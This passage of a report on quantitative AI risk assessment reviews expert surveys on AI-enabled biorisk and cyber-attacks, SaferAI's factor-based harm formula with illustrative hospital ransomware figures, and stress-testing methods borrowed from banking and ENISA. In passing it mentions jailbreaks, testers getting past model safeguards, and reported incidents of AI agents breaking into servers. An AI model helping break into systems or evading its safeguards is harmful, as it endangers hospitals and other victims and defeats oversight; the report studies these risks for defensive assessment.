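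The experts disagreed much more than these means show. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes uncertainty about the panel's mean. About 120 people claimed expertise in this risk. If they all answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, so many answers were probably near zero and a fair number above 50%. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, most of all for risks with no historical record.

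The questions also fall short of the standard for an answerable question. They give a clear period but don't define the event precisely. Experts could have had in mind either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, which is a far higher threshold. "Weapons and cyber-attacks" includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals with ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues deliberately limited the mitigation scenario to one sentence to avoid anchoring experts on details, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. A provider could use the results to decide which risks deserve attention first, but couldn't use the table's 21% in a scenario about hospitals.

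### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute chose a much narrower event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) to estimate the probability of such an epidemic, and how that probability would change if AI passed certain tests or governments took certain measures.

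The median expert put the risk at 0.3% as things stood and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and the law required companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

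Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The institute's next study produced a surprise in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, some of them without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

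| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. The models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about how much current models could help a novice.

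AI passed a written test sooner than experts expected, but it helped people with laboratory work less than they expected. A provider can't correct for this by adjusting every expert estimate in the same direction, because the direction of the error depends on the question.

Sixty-five forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, and either could explain the convergence.

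In the first survey, the median expert thought the risk would be five times higher if AI matched the virologists. AI did match them, yet the forecasters in the trial study, who answered some months later, still began with a median of 0.3%. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the two panels had different members and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But people may well overreact to a hypothetical when a questionnaire draws their attention to it, and SaferAI's elicitation consists largely of hypotheticals, one for each benchmark task.

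### Scarce experts and their interests

Few people understand both AI and hospital security, or both AI and virology, and elicitation takes a lot of their time. A scenario with twenty quantities to estimate at five levels of capability would need 100 questions. Each question has four parts and is answered twice, so each expert would give 800 numbers. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so a single round would take at least five days. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario took each expert up to a month of part-time work, even though they leave out the effect of AI on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without it.

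Some of the same people also worked on several of these studies. Luca Righetti co-wrote the first biorisk study and advised SaferAI on its method. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Ze Shen Chin, who developed the seven dimensions for classifying AI risks, both co-wrote the 272-expert study, and many of their co-authors also sat on its panel. This is not improper, but two assessments may agree because the same few people worked on both.

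A provider's own staff know an unreleased model best, but they also gain most from its release. Outside specialists may hope for another contract or continued access, so both groups may have reason to underestimate risks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may instead be more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Jiang and colleagues suggest recording why experts decline to take part, and mention one trial that chose its experts at random. Random choice is hardly possible when only a dozen people qualify, but a provider could still name its experts and disclose their interests while keeping their individual answers anonymous.

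### Anchoring and overconfidence

People who see a number tend to stay close to it, so Hemming and colleagues hold back background data until after the first round. Without data, however, experts may guess wildly. Murray and colleagues instead give their experts base rates and past cases from the start, though the experts may then simply repeat them.

In SaferAI's test with falsified probabilities, an expert objected to all three false values, but the figures shown may still have influenced the expert's answers. The team had warned the expert that some values might be false. It had raised its own estimate for one step from 50% to 85%. The expert called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The team had raised another estimate from 70% to 90%, and the expert again found the figures only a little high. The expert noticed the direction of each error, but nobody can tell whether the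 expert would have answered 60% without seeing the 85%. A provider that drafts its own estimates and sends them to experts for comment runs the same risk.

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. If an expert gives ten ranges, each with 70% confidence, about seven should contain the true value, but in practice fewer often do. The four-part question reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. SaferAI also gives its experts practice exercises and has superforecasters question their reasons.

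### Events without test questions

Nobody can check directly whether 0.3% or 1.5% is the better estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. At a constant rate, 0.3% means one epidemic in about 330 years and 1.5% means one in about 67, so ten years without an epidemic would hardly help to decide between them. The forecasters' estimates varied even more. In the first round of the trial study, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

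An assessor can test how well experts forecast by asking them about the earlier steps of a scenario, whose outcomes will be known within months. Experts could predict the results of uplift trials, scores on new benchmarks and counts of reported attacks. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions before studies of AI-assisted hacking.

Skill at such questions may not carry over to estimating the risk of catastrophes. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. This difference is small compared with the 200-fold range, so weighting experts by performance, as Cooke's model does, probably would not have changed the overall estimate much. Test questions would still be useful for the steps they resemble, and they would help identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

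### Language models as substitute experts

A language model can answer 800 questions in an afternoon, so Murray and colleagues tried using one as an estimator. They had a model write profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as a professional who simulates attacks on large companies. For each profile, the estimator identified the skills a benchmark task requires, set a plausible range for the step in question, criticised its own reasoning and then gave a probability. The prompt included a warning that its past estimates had been overconfident. The team took the mean of the five answers.

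The estimates were sensible in several respects. They rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and moved in the right direction when the team made the attackers or the defences stronger. They also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts in trend and reasoning. On a full scenario, the estimator predicted less help from a model that had mastered Cybench, a benchmark of exercises from hacking competitions, than the human experts did. Its stated reason, that such exercises differ from real attacks, is fair.

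Murray and colleagues also checked whether the estimator gave similar answers when it started from a model's Cybench score or its BountyBench score. The answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the team concluded that the estimator was consistent. This check would not detect a constant error, such as an estimator adding 20 percentage points to every answer.

Agreement with human experts is also an uncertain standard. In the laboratory trial, a language model that matched the median virologist would have predicted that 40% of novices with AI would succeed, but only 5.2% did. A better test would use questions with known answers, such as putting the trial's questions to a model whose training data ended before the results came out and comparing its errors with the superforecasters' errors.

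Five profiles of one model also provide much less independent evidence than five experts. They share the same training data and probably the same blind spots, so averaging their answers reduces random variation but leaves shared mistakes in place. An analyst could easily mistake close agreement among them for certainty. A provider that used its own model would have the further problem of relying on the system under assessment to estimate its own danger.

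It is safer to use language models to prepare the work of human experts. Models can draft estimates for every quantity in a scenario, so that the few available specialists can focus on the quantities that affect the result most. To avoid anchoring, the specialists should give their own figures before they see the draft. Models can also summarise written comments between rounds, as they did in the 272-expert study, where participants could check each summary against the original comments below it.

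## Calculating risk from the steps of a scenario

Experts can estimate how often criminals get into a hospital operator's systems, but a provider has to judge the whole scenario, from the number of criminals to the harm they do. SaferAI's method for putting the pieces together has six steps, which Murray and colleagues set out in this order:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent the whole risk.
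2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that serve as evidence for the factors.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model with a given score, which gives the uplift.
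6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that produces a range for the annual harm.

The third step is difficult because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, so there is little public data on how often each step of an attack works. For cyber-attacks, Murray and colleagues mostly used figures from the previous two or three years, which at least predate widespread use of AI by criminals. Errors in the baseline matter because thresholds may depend on it. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* raises the possibility of a threshold at the point where AI increases cybercrime by 10%, and applying it would require knowing what cybercrime already costs.

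### The formula

For misuse, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each step of the attack:

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The figures below apply this to the criminals who extort a hospital operator. They are all illustrative.

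| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of entry | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability of spread, after entry | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of disruption, after spread | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of lasting harm, after disruption | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | €4m | €4m |

Without the model: 20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) × €4m = 100 × 0.06 × €4m = €24m

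With the model: 30 × 5 × (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) × €4m = 150 × 0.105 × €4m = €63m

The uplift is €39m a year, which makes the harm about 2.6 times as great. The last two probabilities stay the same because they depend on how well the hospitals cope, which the attackers' model doesn't change.

The assessor can also work out how much each factor contributes to the uplift. The number of groups rises by a factor of 1.5, entry by 1.4 and spread by 1.25, for a total uplift of about 2.6 (1.5 × 1.4 × 1.25). Murray and colleagues divide the uplift in proportion to the logarithms of these factors, which here attributes 42% to the extra groups, 35% to entry and 23% to spread. A provider that tested only the model's hacking skills would therefore miss the largest contribution, which comes from criminals who would not otherwise have tried.

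An annual average doesn't show how bad a single event could be. Six attacks a year at €4m each give an average loss of €24m a year, and so does a 1% yearly chance of one attack that costs €2.4bn. The AI Act is aimed much more at the second kind of risk, so a provider should report the probability and the severity as well as their product. The €4m also has to include a monetary value for injuries to patients. An assessor who objects to this can repeat the calculation using deaths or serious injuries instead of euros.

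### Benchmark scores as risk indicators

SaferAI's experts estimate each factor for benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, so an assessor can later read off a value from a new model's score. For example, the experts might put the probability of entry at 0.55 for a model that can solve only easy tasks, 0.7 for one that can also solve tasks of medium difficulty, and 0.85 for one that can solve the hardest task in the benchmark. The assessor interpolates if a model falls between two of these tasks.

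The scale works only if the tasks can be ordered by difficulty. Cybench's 40 tasks can be ordered by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and had a specialist check part of the result. But models sometimes fail an easier task and solve a harder one, and then they have no exact place on the scale.

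SaferAI looked at more than 20 cyber benchmarks before choosing these two. It rejected most of the others because they use multiple-choice questions, which are unlike real attacks, or use another AI system to mark answers, which makes scores hard to compare over time. It also wanted benchmarks that the best models were still far from completing. Once a model solves every task, a much stronger successor would get the same score, and the experts would have to start again with harder tasks.

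Even a good benchmark score is only indirect evidence. A model with modest general scores may still be dangerous in a particular field, as Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The €63m figure above uses a single value for each input, although the experts would have given ranges. Monte Carlo simulation uses those ranges by calculating the result many times, each time with values drawn at random from them.

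The assessor first turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, SaferAI uses one whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If an attack most likely costs €3m but could cost anything from €1m to €11m, the mean is (1 + 4 × 3 + 11)/6 = €4m. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the damage could be up to €8m above €3m but at most €2m below it.

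A computer then draws one value for each factor and multiplies them. Two draws for the hospital scenario might be

12 × 4 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7) × €2m ≈ €6m

45 × 7 × (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7) × €9m ≈ €572m.

None of these values is implausible, but the second result is almost a hundred times the first because several moderately high values coincided. After many thousands of draws, the assessor can report the median, the middle 90% of results, or the share of results above a limit. For example, if a fifth of the results exceed €100m, the assessor estimates a 20% probability that average annual harm exceeds €100m.

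SaferAI's simulation estimates average damage, so it covers uncertainty about the factors but leaves out luck, such as whether the criminals happen to hit one hospital operator or nine in a given year. A forecast of next year's actual damage would need a wider range.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose half of all hospital operators have weak defences and half have strong ones. Attackers get in 80% of the time at the weak ones and 20% at the strong ones, an average of 0.5. Their chances of spreading are 70% and 10%, an average of 0.4. An assessor who multiplies the averages gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The correct figure is

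(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.29.

The averages are misleading because attackers who get in are mostly inside weakly defended networks, where spreading is also easier. Correcting for this raises the baseline harm from €24m to about €35m. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. SaferAI asks experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded, which should solve the problem if they do so consistently.

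SaferAI does not model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, though a higher success rate attracts more attackers. Suppose the model is equally likely to be a poor tool, with 20 groups attacking and a success rate of 0.05, or a good one, with 40 groups and a rate of 0.16. The averages are still 30 groups and 0.105, which give €63m, but the two cases come to €20m and €128m, which average €74m. SaferAI limits this error by taking all the values in one draw from the same expert, so that one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers is not combined with another's low estimate of the success rate.

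Scenarios with several routes have a similar trap. The criminals can also do lasting harm by publishing stolen records, without disrupting any hospital. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases once they have spread through the network. The complete routes then have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. Treating them as independent gives 1 − (0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 0.098. But both routes need the same entry and the same spread, so the assessor should count those once and combine only what follows:

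0.5 × 0.4 × [1 − (0.7 × 0.8)] = 0.088.

### Nine scenarios of AI-assisted hacking

In 2025, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, each covering a different kind of cyber-attack. They approached 43 specialists, but only nine took part, and those nine estimated just one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary specialists. SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, puts one scenario with human experts at $10,000 and eight weeks. A large AI company could easily afford that for all nine scenarios, so finding willing experts is probably harder than finding the money.

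The study compares attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of the time, and attackers with a hypothetical model that solves every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. For the best AI of the time, it uses scores from two different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 scored 12.5% on BountyBench.

With these models, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and it was higher still with the hypothetical model. In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, it fell below the baseline. The simulated specialists' explanation was that AI tools of the time would mislead such skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the calculation. The simulated specialists' ranges were often narrower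 than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the mean, so part of the apparent fall does not reflect an effect of AI.

The team had both human and simulated estimates for the ransomware scenario. The human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if the number of actors, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the result would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the correct figure, or about 37 times too small.

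SaferAI assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves and that attackers can use the model without any safeguards. Both assumptions probably raise the estimates. A provider could relax the second assumption by adding a factor for access to the model. If safeguards kept four in five groups from using the model in the hospital scenario, and the uplift shrank in proportion, it would fall from €39m to about €8m. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI had not yet tested the estimates against records of real attacks.

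The relative findings are more useful. In the ransomware scenario, the risk estimate depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, probably because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic. The main obstacles also changed in a way that a defender could act on without believing the dollar figures. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a machine was a bigger obstacle than moving to other machines, but with the AI of late 2025, moving to other machines was the bigger obstacle.

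Both models in the study are now several generations old. In principle, an assessor only has to enter a newer model's scores to update the estimate, but one critic of the summary doubts that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. SaferAI largely agrees and is adding evidence from simulated networks, transcripts and incident trackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by studying how much AI helps human attackers. The break-in at Hugging Face raises a different problem, because the formula starts with the number of criminal groups and no such group was involved in that attack.

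### Bottlenecks and the cost of an attack

A model that makes attacks cheaper may increase their number even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore look at cost in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks and drew up seven typical attack chains. The attempts include requests as modest as help with researching a published flaw, so not all of them were attacks, let alone successful ones.

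To find out where attackers spend their effort, ten of Google's security experts estimated the resources that attackers without AI would need to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it needs at least 10% of the total resources. Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) was a bottleneck in nine cases and took 36% of the resources on average, while reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

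These shares limit how much a model can help. If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, an average attack would cost 18% less, and a group with a fixed budget could make about 1.2 times as many attempts. Even if weaponisation were free, the group could make only about 1.6 times as many. In SaferAI's formula, this would appear as a rise in attempts per actor. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate a probability for each step, because adding up costs means converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. However, they regard the two approaches as complementary.

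Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. It often failed because of simple mistakes in its commands, and the researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That judgment is out of date, since OpenAI's agents broke into dozens of servers in July 2026. The cost shares are probably less outdated because they describe attacks without AI.

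### From a laboratory skill to an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a similar chain for a much rarer event, an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes on purpose. The model has six parameters: the number of people at each level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share who would be stopped, the number who would try in a given year, the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

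Righetti estimates what would happen if AI enabled a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The brackets contain the middle 90% of simulated results.

| | Without such AI | With such AI, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
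| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had seen the original analysis and may have anchored on it. Their estimates also varied widely, with the upper estimate of deaths with AI about 250 times the lower one.

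The estimates assume a hypothetical level of ability, so they don't go out of date when a particular model does. Evaluators still have to determine whether a real model has reached that level. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models from the summer of 2025 gave novices no measurable advantage, which suggests that those models had not reached it. Later models would need a new trial. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that this kind of advantage is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work requires unwritten, practical knowledge.

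GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies the same kind of reasoning to programs that spread by themselves between computers. The median expert surveyed thought a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 would be roughly three times as likely if the relevant AI ability became widely available. Estimates of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

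### Bands and scores

The Code also accepts much coarser estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, sort likelihood and severity into bands that span orders of magnitude and combine them in a matrix with ten risk levels. For likelihood, they multiply only three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that harm follows. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe as semi-quantitative, plots impact categories against likelihood categories so that officials can compare a pandemic with a cyber-attack.

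Bands suit the evidence better when expert estimates differ by a factor of 200, as they did for the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak. They work less well for measuring uplift. With a band from €10m to €100m, the hospital scenario stays in the same band with or without the model, even though the model more than doubles the harm. If the baseline were €65m, the same uplift of €39m would move the scenario up a band. A provider can avoid this problem by calculating with full ranges and using bands only to present the result.

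Qualitative scores such as "low" and "moderate" are quicker still, but analysts cannot multiply them. Converting them to numbers does not help, because an event scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood is not necessarily twice as likely as one scored 2. Words may still be the best choice where the steps themselves are in dispute. For loss of control, SaferAI says in the discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it is pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach.

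### False precision

Critics object that a figure such as €63m looks like a measurement but only combines a series of guesses. The critic who doubted the benchmarks would rather show experts everything known about a new model and ask them directly to estimate the annual damage. The experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as better defences after a bad year or a surge of attackers once the crime proves profitable. SaferAI finds that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but the critic distrusts this agreement, because experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and the assessor's formula hides that disagreement.

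SaferAI replies that its experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each be imagining a different attack. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a total can't show. Neither side has tested which approach is more accurate for AI. SaferAI hopes to use both and compare the results. Any provider could do this with little extra work by also asking its panel for the total. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that the formula is missing something important.

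The best argument for numerical estimates is that other people can find mistakes in them. If one assessor arrives at €63m and another at €20m, they can compare their inputs and may find that they disagree only about the number of groups. Two assessors who write "moderate" and "low" have much less to compare. SaferAI cites the first systematic attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear reactors, a 1975 US study known as WASH-1400. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults that same year. The precedent is encouraging, but it may not fully apply to AI, because reactor engineers had designed the parts of the machines they were studying and the operators were not trying to cause an accident.

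Numerical estimates can also be checked against what happens. The hospital example predicts a rise from 6 successful attacks a year to about 16. If that prediction were right, the attacks were independent and the criminals had the model, the chance of seeing 6 or fewer in a year would be below 1%. With good records, one such year would therefore be strong evidence against the estimate. Righetti's estimate of 1% a year for an epidemic can't be tested this way, because the event is too rare. So a provider can reasonably publish a number for frequent crimes and correct it later. For unprecedented catastrophes, it should give the range at least as much prominence as the central figure, and should not let a release depend on whether the estimate is 0.9% or 1.1%.

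## Stress-testing scenarios and safety conclusions

The €63m a year figure for the hospital scenario is what an assessor expects to happen. A provider that calls this risk acceptable also needs to know how wrong the assumptions could be before that conclusion fails. Bank supervisors routinely answer such questions with stress tests. The assessor only has to show that the bad conditions in a stress test could occur, not that they are likely, because the test isn't a forecast.

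### Four exercises

The simplest stress test changes one assumption and keeps the rest fixed. If the number of criminal groups rises from 30 to 90, the expected harm triples to €189m. This takes minutes and shows which inputs matter most, but bad conditions often occur together. A severe combined scenario therefore changes several assumptions at once to reflect a common cause. In a reverse stress test, the assessor starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the conditions that would produce it.

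An assessor can do all of this alone at a desk, but a live tabletop exercise needs the people who would handle the crisis. They sit together and respond to a scenario as an organiser reveals it in stages. The organiser learns whether they notice the problem, know who has the authority to decide, and can reach one another. The exercise can expose problems that an assessor could not find by calculation, such as the only engineer who can cut off an account being on holiday.

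| Exercise | Hospital example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One changed assumption | Three times as many criminal groups | Problems that arrive together |
| Severe combined scenario | More groups, and hospitals that cope badly | Severe cases that nobody wrote down |
| Reverse stress test | What would bring losses to €500m a year? | How likely those conditions are |
| Live tabletop exercise | The provider's staff learn on a Friday evening that criminals are using the model against hospitals | The size of the harm |

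"Stress-testing" sometimes also means adversarial testing of the model itself, such as red-teaming, which Measure 3.2 of the Code lists among the methods of model evaluation. The results of this testing are an input to a stress test. If testers find that a patient attacker can get past the safeguards, the assessor assumes that criminals do the same and recalculates the harm. Even if the model holds up well against testers, the safety conclusion can fail for another reason, such as hospitals having poor backups.

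### How supervisors test banks

Every two years, the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a stress test of the EU's largest banks. In the latest one, 64 banks with about 75% of the sector's assets worked through the same adverse scenario. In that scenario, geopolitical tension and trade barriers cause a long recession. The EU's economy shrinks by 6.3% and unemployment rises by 5.8 percentage points over three years, and share prices halve in the first year.

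According to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results*, the banks would lose a combined €547bn. Their capital ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points but stay above 12%. This ratio compares a bank's best loss-absorbing capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its assets weighted by risk. Every bank would keep more of this capital than its supervisor requires, though one would fall below a separate leverage requirement.

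Banks calculate most of the losses with their own models, within strict limits, and supervisors review the results. On some items, banks have no choice. In 2025, for example, the EBA introduced binding formulas for interest rates on loans and deposits, partly because many banks' own projections had ended up close to the permitted limits. EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), the draft method for the next round, also requires banks to assume that the size and mix of their business stay the same for three years, so a bank can't reduce its projected losses by assuming it will shrink. The draft sets no pass mark, and supervisors use the results as one input to their regular review of each bank.

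Who sets each part of a stress test matters as much as the formulas, because a bank that chose the scenario, the formulas and its own response could pass almost any test. According to the EBA, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board write the adverse scenario for the 2027 test, so the banks do not choose it.

Some of these rules would carry over to AI quite easily. The equivalent of an unchanging balance sheet would be to assess a model with its current safeguards, not those the provider hopes to add later. Several providers could also assume the same number of attackers, with the same skills and budget.

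### Starting from the loss

In 2026, the ECB ran a reverse stress test on 110 banks that it supervises directly. It gave them the outcome, a fall of at least 3 percentage points in the capital ratio, and asked each bank to write a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, the ECB based the target on national banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years. The median fall among them was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so the target was somewhat worse than a typical crisis.

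The banks came up with very different scenarios, including wars, sanctions, interrupted energy supplies and political instability. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. When asked which operational disruptions their scenario might bring, 86 of the 110 banks named cyber-attacks. A common scenario would not have produced this variety, but supervisors can't readily rank banks that have each imagined a different crisis.

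Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. According to ECB Banking Supervision, a bank that needs an implausibly severe scenario may be safe, or its model may barely respond to adverse conditions. An AI provider whose calculation never produces a catastrophe would face the same ambiguity. The provider could test the calculation by entering the conditions of a real incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and checking whether the result resembles what happened.

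The ECB also asked how the banks would respond. About 59% would suspend or cut dividends, and 40% would sell portfolios of loans or other assets. Each bank's plan looks sensible on its own, but prices fall when many banks sell at once. The ECB did not let banks count on new government support. AI providers could make a similar mistake if they all relied on the same few security firms to contain an attack, or on hospitals to install a patch within days.

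### Stress tests for cyber-attacks

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has adapted the method for hospitals, power companies and other critical services. ENISA's *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025) has five steps:

1. The authority chooses the organisations, the broad scenarios and the aims of the test.
2. It refines the scenarios and picks measures of resilience, such as the time an organisation takes to detect an attack or recover from it.
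3. The organisations work through the scenarios separately, usually by filling in a questionnaire.
4. The authority looks for gaps, both in single organisations and across the sector, such as a supplier on which everyone depends.
5. It recommends improvements and checks whether the organisations make them.

Respondents to the questionnaire repeatedly assume that a defence has failed. In ENISA's hospital example, a phishing email reaches office staff. The hospital lists the measures that should stop it, then answers the next question as if none of them had worked. The attackers then try to spread to other computers, and later to medical devices. The hospital also rates the danger to patients and estimates how fast it would detect the attack and restore its systems.

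Written answers can be too optimistic, so some supervisors ask for proof. In a 2024 test, the ECB asked 109 banks to assume that all preventive measures had failed and that attackers had compromised a core system. It required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery of their IT systems and provide evidence that the recovery had worked.

An AI provider could answer the same kind of questions, such as who would notice if its filter against biological weapons stopped working, how soon they would notice, and how quickly the company could cut off access. In past incidents, OpenAI took about nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, and Anthropic's filters were off for some contractors' traffic for eleven months. A provider that writes "within an hour" in the questionnaire should have to explain what has changed since those incidents.

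ENISA notes that organisations may hold back in a compulsory test for fear of penalties, and that in a voluntary test they may send incomplete data or ignore the recommendations. When Belgium tested its energy companies, some were reluctant to share detailed security plans, which limited what the authority could learn.

ENISA's test also doesn't measure cooperation, because each organisation answers alone and in its own time. ENISA suggests an authority could follow it with a live exercise. For the hospital scenario, the exercise might bring together the provider's incident team, hospital managers, the maker of the records program and officials from the AI Office. They would probably discover ordinary problems, such as the hospital not knowing which model the criminals used and the provider not knowing which hospital they attacked. One successful exercise is weak evidence that the next crisis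 will go well, because the result depends on who took part and how hard the organiser pushed them.

Financial authorities have begun similar work on AI. In January 2026, a committee of the UK parliament called for AI-specific stress tests (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The Bank of England's deputy governor rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank is running scenario analysis and simulations, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that these will test whether AI trading agents might copy one another and deepen a market sell-off. Such tests concern the financial system's exposure to AI and don't settle whether a particular model is safe to release.

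### From one break-in to a systemic event

A test of one hospital operator can't show that the harm could spread at scale, as the AI Act's definition requires. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, has published a model of how a local failure becomes a general one. Ros (2020), in *The making of a cyber crash*, divides the process into four phases:

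- **Context:** a threat meets a weakness in something valuable.
- **Shock:** the incident causes its first technical and business damage.
- **Amplification:** features of the wider system make the damage worse and carry it to other organisations.
- **Systemic event:** the system can no longer absorb the damage.

In the hospital scenario, the shock is the loss of patient records. Shared software could amplify it by exposing many operators to the same attack, and so could a shortage of specialists who can restore systems. The event becomes systemic, at least for health care, when a whole region can't treat its emergencies.

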